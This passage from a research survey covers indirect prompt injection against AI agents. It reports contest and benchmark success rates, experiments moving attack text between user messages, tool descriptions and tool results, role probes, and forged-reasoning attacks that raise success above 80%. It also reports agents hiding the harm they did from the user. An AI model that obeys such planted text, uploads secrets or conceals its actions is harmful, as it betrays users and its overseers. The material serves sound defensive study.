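Gray Swan ran a second contest that covered only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each attempt began partway through a conversation. The user had made an ordinary request, and while working on it the agent had just opened an email, file or web page containing the contestant's text. The agent was therefore certain to see the text, and the contest measured only whether it obeyed. Unlike most real attackers, contestants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they got only one turn, so they couldn't adapt to the agent's reply within the same conversation.

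In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harm and then gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. This requirement lowers the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final answer concealed the harm in only about 53% of those, which gives the reported 8.5%. The most resistant models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts.

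These single-digit rates can't be compared directly with the 27.1% from 2025 to show that agents had become far safer, because the later contest divided successes by attempts instead of sessions. Per attempt, the two contests had almost the same overall rate, about 3.4% in 2025 (for both kinds of attack together) and 3.2% in 2026. The 2026 figure also depends on what counts as an attempt, since contestants could try a text privately and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. Counting only the 67,634 attacks they submitted, 12.8% succeeded.

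A low success rate per attempt is only limited reassurance. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady pace throughout the contest, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. They eventually got Opus 4.5 to misbehave in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of successful attacks, the 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. An attacker can therefore develop an attack against the most resistant model and expect it to work on others.

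The agent's working environment affected the success rate less than the model did. On average, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that call tools such as email or shopping services, 3.1% on agents that operate a computer through its screen, and 2.5% on coding agents. But rates differed widely between models, and attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a computer.

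Indirect attacks succeeded more often in *INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark with easier conditions for the attacker than the contest. They compromised 19.6% of runs on average, ranging from 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.9% for a small Gemini model. Haiku 4.5's rate in the contest was only 1.3%. *INFUSE* also shows that a failed attack can do damage, because Haiku 4.5 completed 75.0% of users' tasks without attacks and 52.6% with them.

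### Anthropic's figures by environment

Anthropic publishes separate prompt injection success rates for coding, computer use and browsing. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the model could reason before acting and had no safeguards specific to prompt injection. The first row comes from Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, and the others come from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1.

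| Model | Coding | Coding, stronger attacker | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0% | – | 17.8% | 0.29% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 2.25% | 0.28% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 0.18% | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 2.50% | 6.04% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 0.07% | 2.64% |

The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan that learns from its own attempts and gets 200 tries at each scenario. Against Opus 4.6 in computer use, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, but at least one of the 200 succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios. In coding, no attempt succeeded against Opus 4.6.

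All these tests almost entirely exclude the chance that an injection never reaches the model. The computer-use test for Opus 4.6 used injections the model could always discover. In the browser test, Anthropic counted only injections the model had viewed, and for the later models it chose environments where the model always encounters the attack. Anthropic expects lower success rates in practice because real agents would miss some of the text and real attackers would know less about their target.

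Changes down a column don't always reflect changes in the models. Coding looks worse after Opus 4.6, for instance, but Gray Swan keeps training Shade and also developed the much stronger version in the third column. Anthropic considers this version a stress test because Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios it attacks. Even so, a model that seemed nearly safe against one attacker failed nine times out of ten against the next.

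The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of zero across 129 test scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In the later September card, which used 110 browser environments, the rate for Opus 5 was again zero with Anthropic's full safeguards, but 2.09% without them. The rate for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was about 31% without safeguards, according to VentureBeat.

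Fable 5.1's coding figures need a further correction, because another model answered most of the requests. Anthropic runs a filter that detects requests related to hacking and passes them to the older Opus 4.8. Coding attacks often trigger this filter, and in the first coding test Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or in the 2,826 it answered in the test with the stronger attacker. The filter may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8, however, leaving Fable 5.1 with easier ones. Users of the product get both models and the filter, so the higher success rate for attacks on the combined system is the relevant figure for them.

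Fable 5.1 also did well on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its recent contests. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. Against other developers' models, the success rate with 15 attempts was 9.2% for the best model and between 24% and 53% for most.

### What happens as agents improve

A more capable agent will get lost less often, so it is more likely to reach planted text. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest treating their success rates for indirect attacks as a lower bound for better agents. In their exposure test, 71% of the attacks succeeded. If the agent had always reached the review and followed the planted instructions as often as before, 97% would have succeeded. The overall rate would fall only if such an agent followed the instructions less than 71% of the time.

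It is unclear whether more capable models resist prompt injection better, and training for resistance seems to matter more than general ability. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on a test of scientific knowledge and found only a weak negative correlation (−0.31), which could easily be chance with 13 models. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models did resist better. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Haiku, 1.0% on Sonnet and 0.5% on Opus. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same knowledge score, and attacks succeeded almost twice as often on Gemini.

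Under those conditions, better agents help planted attacks most. Improved navigation makes it easier for an agent to find an invoice buried in a mailbox, but it doesn't help the attacker when the invoice is attached to the request, because it is already in the input. Better agents are also more likely to finish the user's task while carrying out the attack. In the StakeBench test with products from the same category, agents bought what the attacker wanted in most runs but failed at the shopping task in only 8% to 13%, so most of those users would have received an order that looked normal.

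## What changes when the same attack text is moved?

The contest and StakeBench changed both the attacks and the delivery path. A fair comparison keeps the attack text, user task, tools and success criterion the same and changes only where the text enters the agent's input, so that any difference in the success rate comes from the location.

It is hard to isolate the effect of where an attack comes from, because even a small change in its position in the input can matter. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a study of models that review scientific papers, instructions at the bottom of a paper influenced Gemini 3 Flash much more than the same instructions at the top or in the middle. Position among tool results may matter too. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tests this by placing the same attack in the result of an earlier or a later tool call, across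 20 scenarios, and measuring the success rate separately for each position. An invoice found in a mailbox always enters the input later than an attached one, so a comparison of the two must control for position.

### One text in two parts of a tool

Sakib, Haque and colleagues ran a controlled comparison in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*. They used AgentDojo's four sets of tasks, called suites, which cover banking, Slack, travel and office work. They gave each agent an extra tool that the attacker controls. They appended the attack text to the tool's result in one condition and the same text to its description in the other. They scored both conditions with the same program, which checked the record of tool calls and the final state of the simulated accounts. The experiment covered 13 models and 6,830 attempts.

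On average, attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time through tool results and 31.5% through tool descriptions, but the rates differed greatly between models. This table shows some of those differences. All figures are averages over the four suites, and the last two columns are explained below.

| Model | Tool results | Tool descriptions | Worst place | Risk missed by testing only results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
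| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% | 29.4% | 29.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% | 74.6% | 65.8 points |
| Mistral Small | 32.0% | 33.7% | 40.7% | 8.7 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% | 51.6% | 0.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% | 54.9% | 0 points |
| All 13 models | 37.5% | 31.5% | 46.5% | 9.1 points |

Gemini 3 Flash looks like one of the safest models if we test only attacks in tool results, and GPT-4.1 looks like one of the least safe. When the same text is placed in tool descriptions, Gemini is the most vulnerable of all 13 models and GPT-4.1 is among the safest. The differences were widest in the Slack suite, where moving the text from the result to the description raised Gemini's attack success rate from 20.0% to 98.1% and lowered GPT-4.1's from 96.0% to 4.0%.

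The 13 models form 78 pairs, and in 35 of them (44.9%) the safer model on one path was the less safe on the other. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so a model's rank on tool results is a very poor predictor of its rank on tool descriptions. The share of reversed pairs ranged from 38.5% in travel to 57.7% in office work, so no single suite explains the result.

Neither place is more dangerous in general. When Sakib and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the attempts, the place by itself explained almost none of the variation in success. The fit improved far more than chance could explain when they let the effect of place differ between language models. The attacker's goal mattered even more, since each language model was vulnerable to some goals and resistant to others.

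### GPT-5.4 in the banking suite

GPT-5.4 resisted all 144 banking attacks that arrived through tool results. This doesn't prove that its true success rate is zero, but we can calculate how high the rate could plausibly be. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all 144 fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁴⁴. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/144) ≈ 0.021.

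If the true rate were above 2.1%, there would be less than a 5% chance of 144 failures in a row, so 2.1% is a 95% upper bound. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of attempts, gives almost the same answer.

The same text succeeded in 26 of 144 attempts (18.1%) when it was placed in tool descriptions. That rate is nearly nine times the upper bound for tool results, so chance can't explain the difference. Someone who had tested only tool results could have reported accurate statistics on GPT-5.4 and still greatly overestimated its safety against a malicious tool description.

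The bound is also less secure than it looks, because the 144 attempts are not independent. They combine the same user tasks and attacker goals in different ways, and all of them use one attack template, so a model that has learned to recognize that template would resist every one. GPT-5.4 also resisted every attack through tool results in the other three suites, which brings the total to 403 failed attacks and lowers the calculated bound to about 0.7%. But this bound still applies only to that template, and an attacker could write another.

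### Risk in the worst place

An attacker who can choose where to put the text will choose the place where the agent is weakest. Sakib and colleagues therefore define worst-path risk, which is the higher of the two success rates for a given model and suite:

*R*(worst) = max(*R*(results), *R*(descriptions)).

Subtracting the rate for tool results from the maximum gives the risk that a conventional test misses. Mistral Small shows why the maximum is taken separately in each suite. Its two overall averages are almost equal, but it was more vulnerable through tool results in Slack and through descriptions in the other three suites. An attacker who knew this could choose the more effective location in each suite and succeed more often than either average indicates.

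The missed risk averages 9.1 percentage points, but the median is only 1.4. For five of the 13 models it is zero, because tool results were the worse path in every suite. Without Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, the average falls to 2.1 points. Some of that 2.1 points is probably noise, because the higher of two imprecise measurements tends to be an overestimate.

For most of these models, testing attacks only in tool results gives a reasonable estimate of the worse of the two risks. But the two exceptions were the models that scored best on that test, the only ones with attack success rates below 10% through tool results. Anyone choosing a model by that test would have picked one of them.

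### Can a tester predict the weaker place?

Testing every place takes a lot of resources, so Sakib and colleagues checked whether the place where a model is weaker in three suites predicts where it is weaker in the fourth. The prediction was right in 76.9% of the 52 cases. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 59.6% to 92.3%, because each model contributes four cases that resemble each other.

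Always choosing tool results, a simpler rule, also does fairly well. Tool results were the riskier place in 31 of the 52 cases and tied in another three, so this rule would have been right about 60% of the time, which is at the bottom of the interval. Attacks aimed at the predicted place succeeded 44.0% of the time, against 37.5% for attacks that always used tool results, but the interval for this gain, −1.5 to 18.2 points, includes zero.

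Other models from the same company are a poor guide to where a model is weaker. When the researchers predicted a model's weaker place without any data from its provider, the chosen attacks succeeded only 30.5% of the time, which is worse than always using tool results. Trying five pairs of tasks in both places and then attacking through whichever looked weaker worked better, recovering about 73% of the possible gain.

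### How far the result extends

All the main tests used a single family of attack texts. Each text warns that the tool will produce corrupted output unless the agent first completes another step, and that step is the attacker's goal. The warning makes sense in a tool description, which the agent reads before using the tool, but not in a tool result, which it reads after the tool has run. A text written to suit tool results might have produced a different ranking.

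Sakib and colleagues varied the attack's wording for some of the models that were vulnerable to attacks in tool descriptions. The full text succeeded 42.2% of the time, and removing any one element, such as the urgency or the justification, raised the rate to between 46.7% and 58.3%. The bare instruction succeeded 21.7% of the time. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on one phrase, but the variants all share the same basic design, and the researchers tested them only in tool descriptions.

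A repeat of the comparison outside AgentDojo used four simple scenarios and four models, with five runs of each combination. Gemini 3 Flash again obeyed the description far more often than the result (100% against 0%), and GPT-4.1 again did the reverse (50% against 100%). Llama 3.3 70B had been more vulnerable through tool results in all four AgentDojo suites, but in the new scenarios it obeyed 75% of the descriptions and 25% of the results. With so few scenarios, this reversal could be a quirk of the tasks, but it suggests that the same model can be more vulnerable to descriptions in some settings and to results in others.

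Neither place is the user's message, which matters most for the attached invoice. A tool description is in the input from the start, as an attachment is, but it doesn't come from the user. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) points out that in the chat formats of the Qwen and gpt-oss models, the software writes tool descriptions into a system or developer turn, so a dishonest description can end up beside the operator's own instructions. Sakib and colleagues compared two kinds of planted attack, so their results don't show how either compares with an attack delivered with the request.

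### From the user's message to a tool

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, compared attacks in the user's message with attacks on the tool side. They wrote 98 attacks and tested each one on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each attack, the malicious instruction and the made-up reason for it were the same in both places.

Syed and Yasaei's results for Qwen3 Next 80B show how easily such a comparison can mislead. Attacks succeeded 16.0% of the time when the text was in the user's message and 41.5% of the time when it was on the tool side, so planting the text seemed much more effective. But only the second condition gave the model tools to carry out the attack with, and the two conditions used different tests of success. When they supplied the same tools and the same test in both conditions, the rate for the user's message rose to 83.7%,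 which was 42.2 points higher than the rate for planted text.

With these controls, seven of the ten models followed the text clearly more often when it was in the user's message than when it was on the tool side. Only GPT-OSS 120B followed it clearly more often on the tool side, by 10.5 points. The next table shows the average change in the success rate when the text moves from the user's message to the tool side. "Agent models" are those whose makers advertise tool use as a main aim of their training.

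| New place for the text | Agent models | General models |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | −7.1 points | −44.0 points |
| Description of one tool, aimed at the use of another | −13.3 points | −27.9 points |
| Tool result | −19.4 points | −26.7 points |

The last row is the closest published equivalent to comparing the pasted invoice with the one the agent finds. Both groups obeyed the text less often when it was in a tool result. This matches the direction of the StakeBench result and is the opposite of the 2025 contest result.

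Some of this gap is intended under the laboratories' rules, but it becomes dangerous when the user has pasted in someone else's text. Some of it may also come from agents that never called the tool and so never saw the attack. The row is based on only 24 attacks.

Agent models discounted tool descriptions very little, whereas general models discounted them heavily. Training a model to use tools may teach it to follow the instructions that come with them. Legitimate tools need the model to do this, but an attacker can exploit it. The comparison doesn't prove this explanation, since the two groups of models differ in many other ways.

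Syed and Yasaei also compared attacks in tool descriptions with attacks in tool results. Attacks on agent models succeeded 53.3% of the time in descriptions and 6.7% in results, and nine of the ten models were more vulnerable through descriptions. They conclude that models treat tool descriptions as instructions and tool results as data. That is too general, given how GPT-4.1 behaved in the other study. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 20B and DeepSeek V3 appear in both studies, and in AgentDojo all three were more vulnerable through tool results on average. In Syed and Yasaei's study, at least two of the three must have been more vulnerable through descriptions, since nine of the ten models were. Which place is more vulnerable seems to depend on the combination of model, attack text and task.

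### Swapping harmless instructions

Other researchers have moved ordinary instructions instead of attacks. An early test by Zverev and colleagues, described in *ASIDE* (2025), has 9,160 pairs, each with an instruction and some data. The tester adds an unrelated instruction to either the instruction or the data, and a model scores well if it obeys the added instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second.

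Laddha and colleagues separated three things that normally change together when text comes from another source: its position in the input, its role, and any written label that names the source. Their scenarios contain conflicting instructions, such as two different styles for naming the fields in a file. They tested 14 open-weight models, most both with and without reasoning, and scored almost 1.9 million replies.

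When they put one instruction in a user message and a conflicting one in a tool result, and used both orders equally often, the user's instruction won between 53% and 79% of the replies that followed either. The advantage was statistically clear in 20 of 26 configurations. Models do favor the user, but many of them only slightly, and the order often mattered more:

| Model | Later instruction wins | User's instruction beats tool result |
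|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, without reasoning | 89% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, without reasoning | 62% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58% | 77% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51% | 69% |

The first column covers conflicts among user messages, tool results and saved memory notes. A tool result normally arrives after the user's request, so a model like Qwen3 14B would usually follow the tool result because it comes later. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank roles, depended much less on order.

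The effect of order reversed when both instructions were in the same message, with the first one winning 72% to 95% of the time in every configuration. If this carries over to attacks, a request typed above a pasted invoice would have an advantage over a hostile line in the invoice, but would lose it if the agent fetched the invoice itself. The advantage would help only when the request and the hostile line conflict, and a line asking for an extra copy of the files doesn't conflict with a request for a summary.

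Even the system role protected instructions less than its higher rank would suggest. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, Laddha and colleagues sent an operator's instruction first, either in the system message (the developer message on gpt-oss) or as labeled text in a user message. In all 26 configurations, models followed the operator's instruction over competing ones less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 points. Tool descriptions may be part of the reason, since they sit in the same part of the input as the system message, and moving the instruction changes its position relative to them. On gpt-oss, the higher role did help in other kinds of tasks.

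The models rarely mentioned the conflict, whichever instruction they followed. A keyword search found that at most 2.9% of replies flagged it or hedged. The instructions were short and harmless, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of any training that models have had in spotting attacks.

### Changing only the label

Labeling a text's source has some effect even when the text stays where it is. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models 450 tasks and added a statement labeled as coming from either a trusted or an untrusted source. Changing the label changed the model's action in 5.4% of cases when the statement supported a wrong action, and in 1.7% when it supported the right one.

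They also measured how strongly each model favored the correct action, using the odds it gave to the words of that action. A competing statement lowered this score by 2.08 when marked trusted and by 1.10 when marked untrusted, so the untrusted mark removed about half of the statement's influence. In an experiment by Ye and colleagues, an attack was likewise more successful in a template that presented it as a user's message than in one that presented it as tool output, although an attacker can write such a template too.

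### Words in the request and words in its document

None of these experiments tests the same file both as an attachment and as something the agent finds by itself. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, approximate the attachment half of that comparison. They asked five models to turn supplied documents into industrial paperwork, such as inspection reports and customs forms. Over 3,000 trials, they put each malicious instruction either at the end of the user's prompt or at a random place in the document. The models had no tools and received the document with the request, so both versions resemble an attack delivered with the request.

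The attacks succeeded 73.2% of the time when placed in the prompt and 57.0% when placed in the document. The difference was 21 points for attempts to override the original instructions (58% against 37%) and 14 points for attempts to leak information (72% against 58%). The text in the prompt always came last, which may have helped it, as it did in the test with scientific papers. Still, the models seem to have given somewhat less weight to instructions inside a supplied document than to the user's own words, even though both arrived together.

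Attacks that told the model to replace a true fact with a false one were the most successful in both places. GPT-4o accepted the false fact in every trial. The Claude Sonnet model resisted nearly all the other attacks but accepted false facts 45% of the time. Watson and colleagues suggest that these attacks work because they look like the corrections users routinely make. An invoice that "corrects" the supplier's account number could work the same way, whether the user attached it or the agent found it.

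## Can a model tell who wrote the text it reads?

Moving or relabeling a text can change what a model does with it, but that doesn't explain how the model infers who wrote it. Ye and colleagues propose that models rely mostly on cues anyone can imitate, namely the text's style, its position in the input, and explicit claims such as "the next paragraph comes from the user." The role label is another cue, but often a weak one. They call it role confusion when text gains a role's authority by imitating that role. If they are right, the hostile line in the invoice works because it sounds like something a user would type, whether the user attached the file or the agent found it.

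### Recognizing the source or the attack

A model can resist the hostile line by identifying it as part of a file, which has no authority, or by recognizing a demand for private files as a familiar kind of attack. Against known attacks, both methods lead to a refusal.

A model that identifies the source of a text doesn't need to have seen an attack's wording before, so its resistance should carry over to new attacks, and to new delivery paths as long as it can identify the source there too. A model that has only memorized attacks needs training on each new variety. Memorization also hurts honest users, as Ye and colleagues point out, because a model that distrusts every request to upload a file will hesitate when the user wants one uploaded.

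Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested which of these a model had learned. Their system messages set limits, such as a rule that a financial assistant must refuse to recommend specific investments, and the user asked for something the limits ruled out. They put a sentence canceling the limits in either the user's message or the system message. A model that distinguishes roles should refuse if the sentence is in the user's message and comply if it is in the system message, since operators can lift their own limits.

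The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% of the time when it was in the system message. After training on examples of the instruction hierarchy, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, so the training nearly eliminated the difference between the roles. A conventional test, which puts hostile text only in the user's message, would have made the defense look almost perfect.

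### How a role probe works

Researchers can't tell from behavior alone whether a model misidentified the source of a text or identified it correctly and obeyed the text anyway. Ye and colleagues therefore examined activations, the numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. They built a measuring tool, called a role probe, in four steps.

1. They sampled 250 passages of web text for each model, avoiding text written as instructions or conversation.
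2. They wrapped every passage in each of five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were the same under every label, so the words themselves could not reveal the role. Random filler text kept position from giving it away.
3. They trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations of a single token.
4. They applied the classifier to real conversations, which it had never seen.

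For a token with activations *h*, the probe computes a score for each role *r* and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ),

where training sets the weights *w* and *b*, and the sum runs over all the roles. The probability for the user role, averaged over a stretch of text, is that text's user score. The other roles have scores of the same kind.

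The first real conversation was about growing tomatoes. With the correct labels, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning passages had an average reasoning score of 85%. When the researchers removed every label, the score was still 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in a single user label, the passages scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

They then imitated a planted attack by putting 200 real conversations under a tool label. If the label determined the scores, the user's messages would score near zero as user text and near 100% as tool text.

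| Model | User score under the user label | User score under the tool label | Tool score under the tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool label lowered the user score by only 3 to 12 points. Text in the assistant's style was even harder to relabel, and its assistant score stayed between 85% and 98% under the tool label.

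The probes used by Ye and colleagues clearly show that style and labels push the activations in overlapping directions. They don't establish the paper's conclusion that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model, because the model might also keep a separate record of the label that these probes don't detect. *ASIDE* provides some evidence for such a record, since its classifiers could reliably separate instructions from data in ordinary models after several layers, even on prompts designed to rule out easy clues from the wording. The information may therefore be present but have too little influence on what the model does.

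### Forged reasoning

To test the hypothesis on behavior, Ye and colleagues designed an attack that should work only if a model mistakes outside text for its own thinking. Another language model writes a short passage that imitates the target's reasoning and concludes that the harmful request is allowed. The attacker adds this passage to a user's message or a web page.

In the chat version, a hostile user made 313 harmful requests. Without forged reasoning, the requests succeeded 0% to 4% of the time, even with standard jailbreaks. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to more than 80% on three OpenAI models and to 17% to 52% on three versions of GPT-5, with an average of about 60% across the six. The attack also worked on models from three other companies.

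In the agent version, an honest user asked for a summary of a web page that contained an instruction to upload a file of secrets. The instruction alone succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on most models and 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%. In the published transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, and the agent initially noted that uploading secrets was not allowed.

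The same trick works on both delivery paths, but we can't tell from the two sets of rates which path is more dangerous, because the attacks differed. In the chat attacks, the user was the attacker and asked for harmful content, whereas the goal of the agent attacks was an upload.

The success of the forged passages depended heavily on their style and hardly at all on the quality of their argument. Passages that gave absurd reasons, such as the color of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for those that gave plausible reasons. When the researchers had a model rewrite the passages in ordinary prose with the same argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, changing only the clipped sentence structure reduced the success rate to 26%, and replacing one characteristic two-word phrase reduced it to 42%.

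The probe scores changed in the same direction. The forged passages averaged a reasoning score of 79% on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning, and rewriting them lowered the average to 29%. Across 626 original and rewritten attacks, the attack success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest.

### Does confusion cause the attack to succeed?

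Ordinary planted attacks don't contain forged reasoning, so Ye and colleagues ran another 1,000 attempts with a single fixed command to upload the file. They hid the command in Wikipedia pages and varied only the text around it, using 212 templates. Some templates attributed the command to the user, some attributed it to another role, some imitated the labels of other models' chat formats, and some gave no hint of a source. The agent ran on gpt-oss-20b.

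The success rate rose from 2% in the group of attempts with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. Simply stating in the text that the command came from the user therefore moved the command's activations toward those that a real user label produces.

One possible objection is that claiming to be the user is simply a good tactic, and that the probe score adds nothing. The researchers checked this with a regression that takes the claimed role into account:

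log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × *U* + 0.84 (if the template claims the user role) − 0.64 (if it claims the tool role),

where *U* is the user score on a scale from 0 to 1, and the comparison is with templates that claim the assistant role. A 10-point rise in the user score multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, since exp(0.601) ≈ 1.82. The score therefore predicts success even among templates that claim the same role. But at any given score, claiming to be the user still multiplies the odds by about 2.3 compared with claiming to be the assistant, so the probe doesn't capture everything that such a claim does.

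This evidence is partly correlational. The rewriting experiment shows that style affects whether the forged passages succeed, but it doesn't prove that the effect runs through the activations the probe measures, because a rewrite changes many other things about a text. A stronger test would change the model's internal record of the source and keep the words the same. *ASIDE* includes a test close to this, on a model altered to represent instructions and data differently. When the researchers gave an injected instruction the internal form reserved for instructions, with the same wording, the model followed it almost twice as often.

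Ye and colleagues also tested a limited range of models. They probed four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the strongest closed model they attacked was GPT-5, released in August 2025. They expect further training to teach models to spot forged reasoning, as it has with older attacks, but they expect the underlying weakness to remain until models identify roles properly.

### Labels that do change behavior

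Labels seem to have some effect, since most of the models that Syed and Yasaei tested obeyed the same attack more often when it appeared in the user's message than when it appeared on the tool side.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, found that labels had large effects in a setting without attacks. They inserted a wrong claim, such as a false multiplication, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other runs, they also repeated the claim verbatim as a user message, a tool result or a memory note in the system role. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these outside roles made the model significantly more likely to point out the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

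Part of the gain came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text. Qwen2.5 72B pointed out 16.7% of arithmetic errors when they appeared only in its own reasoning. The rate rose to 40.0% when the researchers repeated the incorrect claim between plain markers with no role, and to 70.0% when they repeated it as a memory note. The tool label was less reliable, raising the arithmetic rate by 73 points for Phi-4 but only 3 for Llama 3.3 70B. The memory note raised Llama's rate by 87 points.

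These results are compatible with role confusion, because a bare sum has little style to outweigh the label, whereas an attacker can choose a style that does. Chen and colleagues also show what an attacker gains when injected text passes as the model's own reasoning. Qwen2.5 72B adopted a false claim in its final answer 83% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from an outside role. One sentence telling the model to treat the memory note as true removed most of this protection, raising the rate to 70%. The protection also depends on the model being able to check the claim, as it can with a multiplication but not with a claim that a supplier has changed banks.

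### Using the probes to detect attacks

If role confusion drives attacks, a high score on outside text should be a warning sign. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five ways of detecting injections from a model's internal activity, including an adapted role probe. Each of two open models was tested on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs. The paper's measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

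| Method | Model | All attacks | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | Qwen3.6 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Role probe | Gemma 4 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention to the outside text | Qwen3.6 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the outside text | Gemma 4 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Classifier trained to spot injections | Qwen3.6 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Classifier trained to spot injections | Gemma 4 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

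The role probe was better at detecting attacks that worked than attacks that failed, as the hypothesis predicts. The classifier was better at detecting the failed attacks, perhaps because an obvious injection is easy for both the classifier and the model to recognize. But with a score of 0.82, the role probe would still rank a random successful attack below a random harmless input about one time in six. A measure of how much attention the model pays to the outside text did better on both models.

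The study does not directly repeat the earlier work. Gupta and Tembey put the outside text inside the user's message, under a heading that marked it as external, and measured how much it resembled a system message. This is closer to a user pasting in an invoice than to an agent finding one. They also replaced some failed attacks with successful versions that presented the hostile instruction as authoritative, and that presentation alone might raise the system score. These replacements made up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma and 7% on Qwen. The probe's advantage on successful attacks was larger on Qwen, so the replacements probably don't explain it.

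### Shortcuts in role learning

In ordinary training data, system messages come first and contain certain kinds of tasks, so a model could do well by relying on these cues instead of the label. Wang, Jiang and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by training Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the system message set a task and the user's message was material for that task. They then tested it on attacks, which it couldn't have memorized because the training examples included none.

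The model's first shortcut was to go by the type of task, treating certain tasks, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appeared. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's answers hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance to one set of attacks from 33% to 72% and to another from 33% to 96%.

The retrained model's second shortcut was to treat whatever came first as the real instruction. In one test it resisted every attack when the system message began with the task. When a general sentence about being an AI assistant came before the task, resistance fell below 50%. Changing only the position numbers that mark each token's place had a similar effect, so the added words were not the cause.

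Their remedy is to leave a gap of 256 or 512 in these position numbers between the last system token and the first user token, so that the model processes the two parts as far apart, and then train it as before. With the original training data, this raised resistance to attempts to extract the system message from 33% to 62% for Llama and from 70% to 92% for Gemma 2 9B. Resistance to task-hijacking attacks rose less, from 33% to 37% for Llama and from 37% to 50% for Gemma.

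Ye and colleagues found the same dependence on position inside gpt-oss-20b. Unlabeled text at the very start of the input had a system score near 100%, while a real system message placed 100 tokens later scored about 5%. In 160 conflicts between system and user instructions, the ratio of the two scores predicted which instruction the model would follow, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a prediction based on length.

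An attached invoice could therefore have a slight advantage over one the agent finds because of its position. But real agents often have long system messages, which would put both invoices well past the point where the effect of position is strong.

### Marking the source in every token

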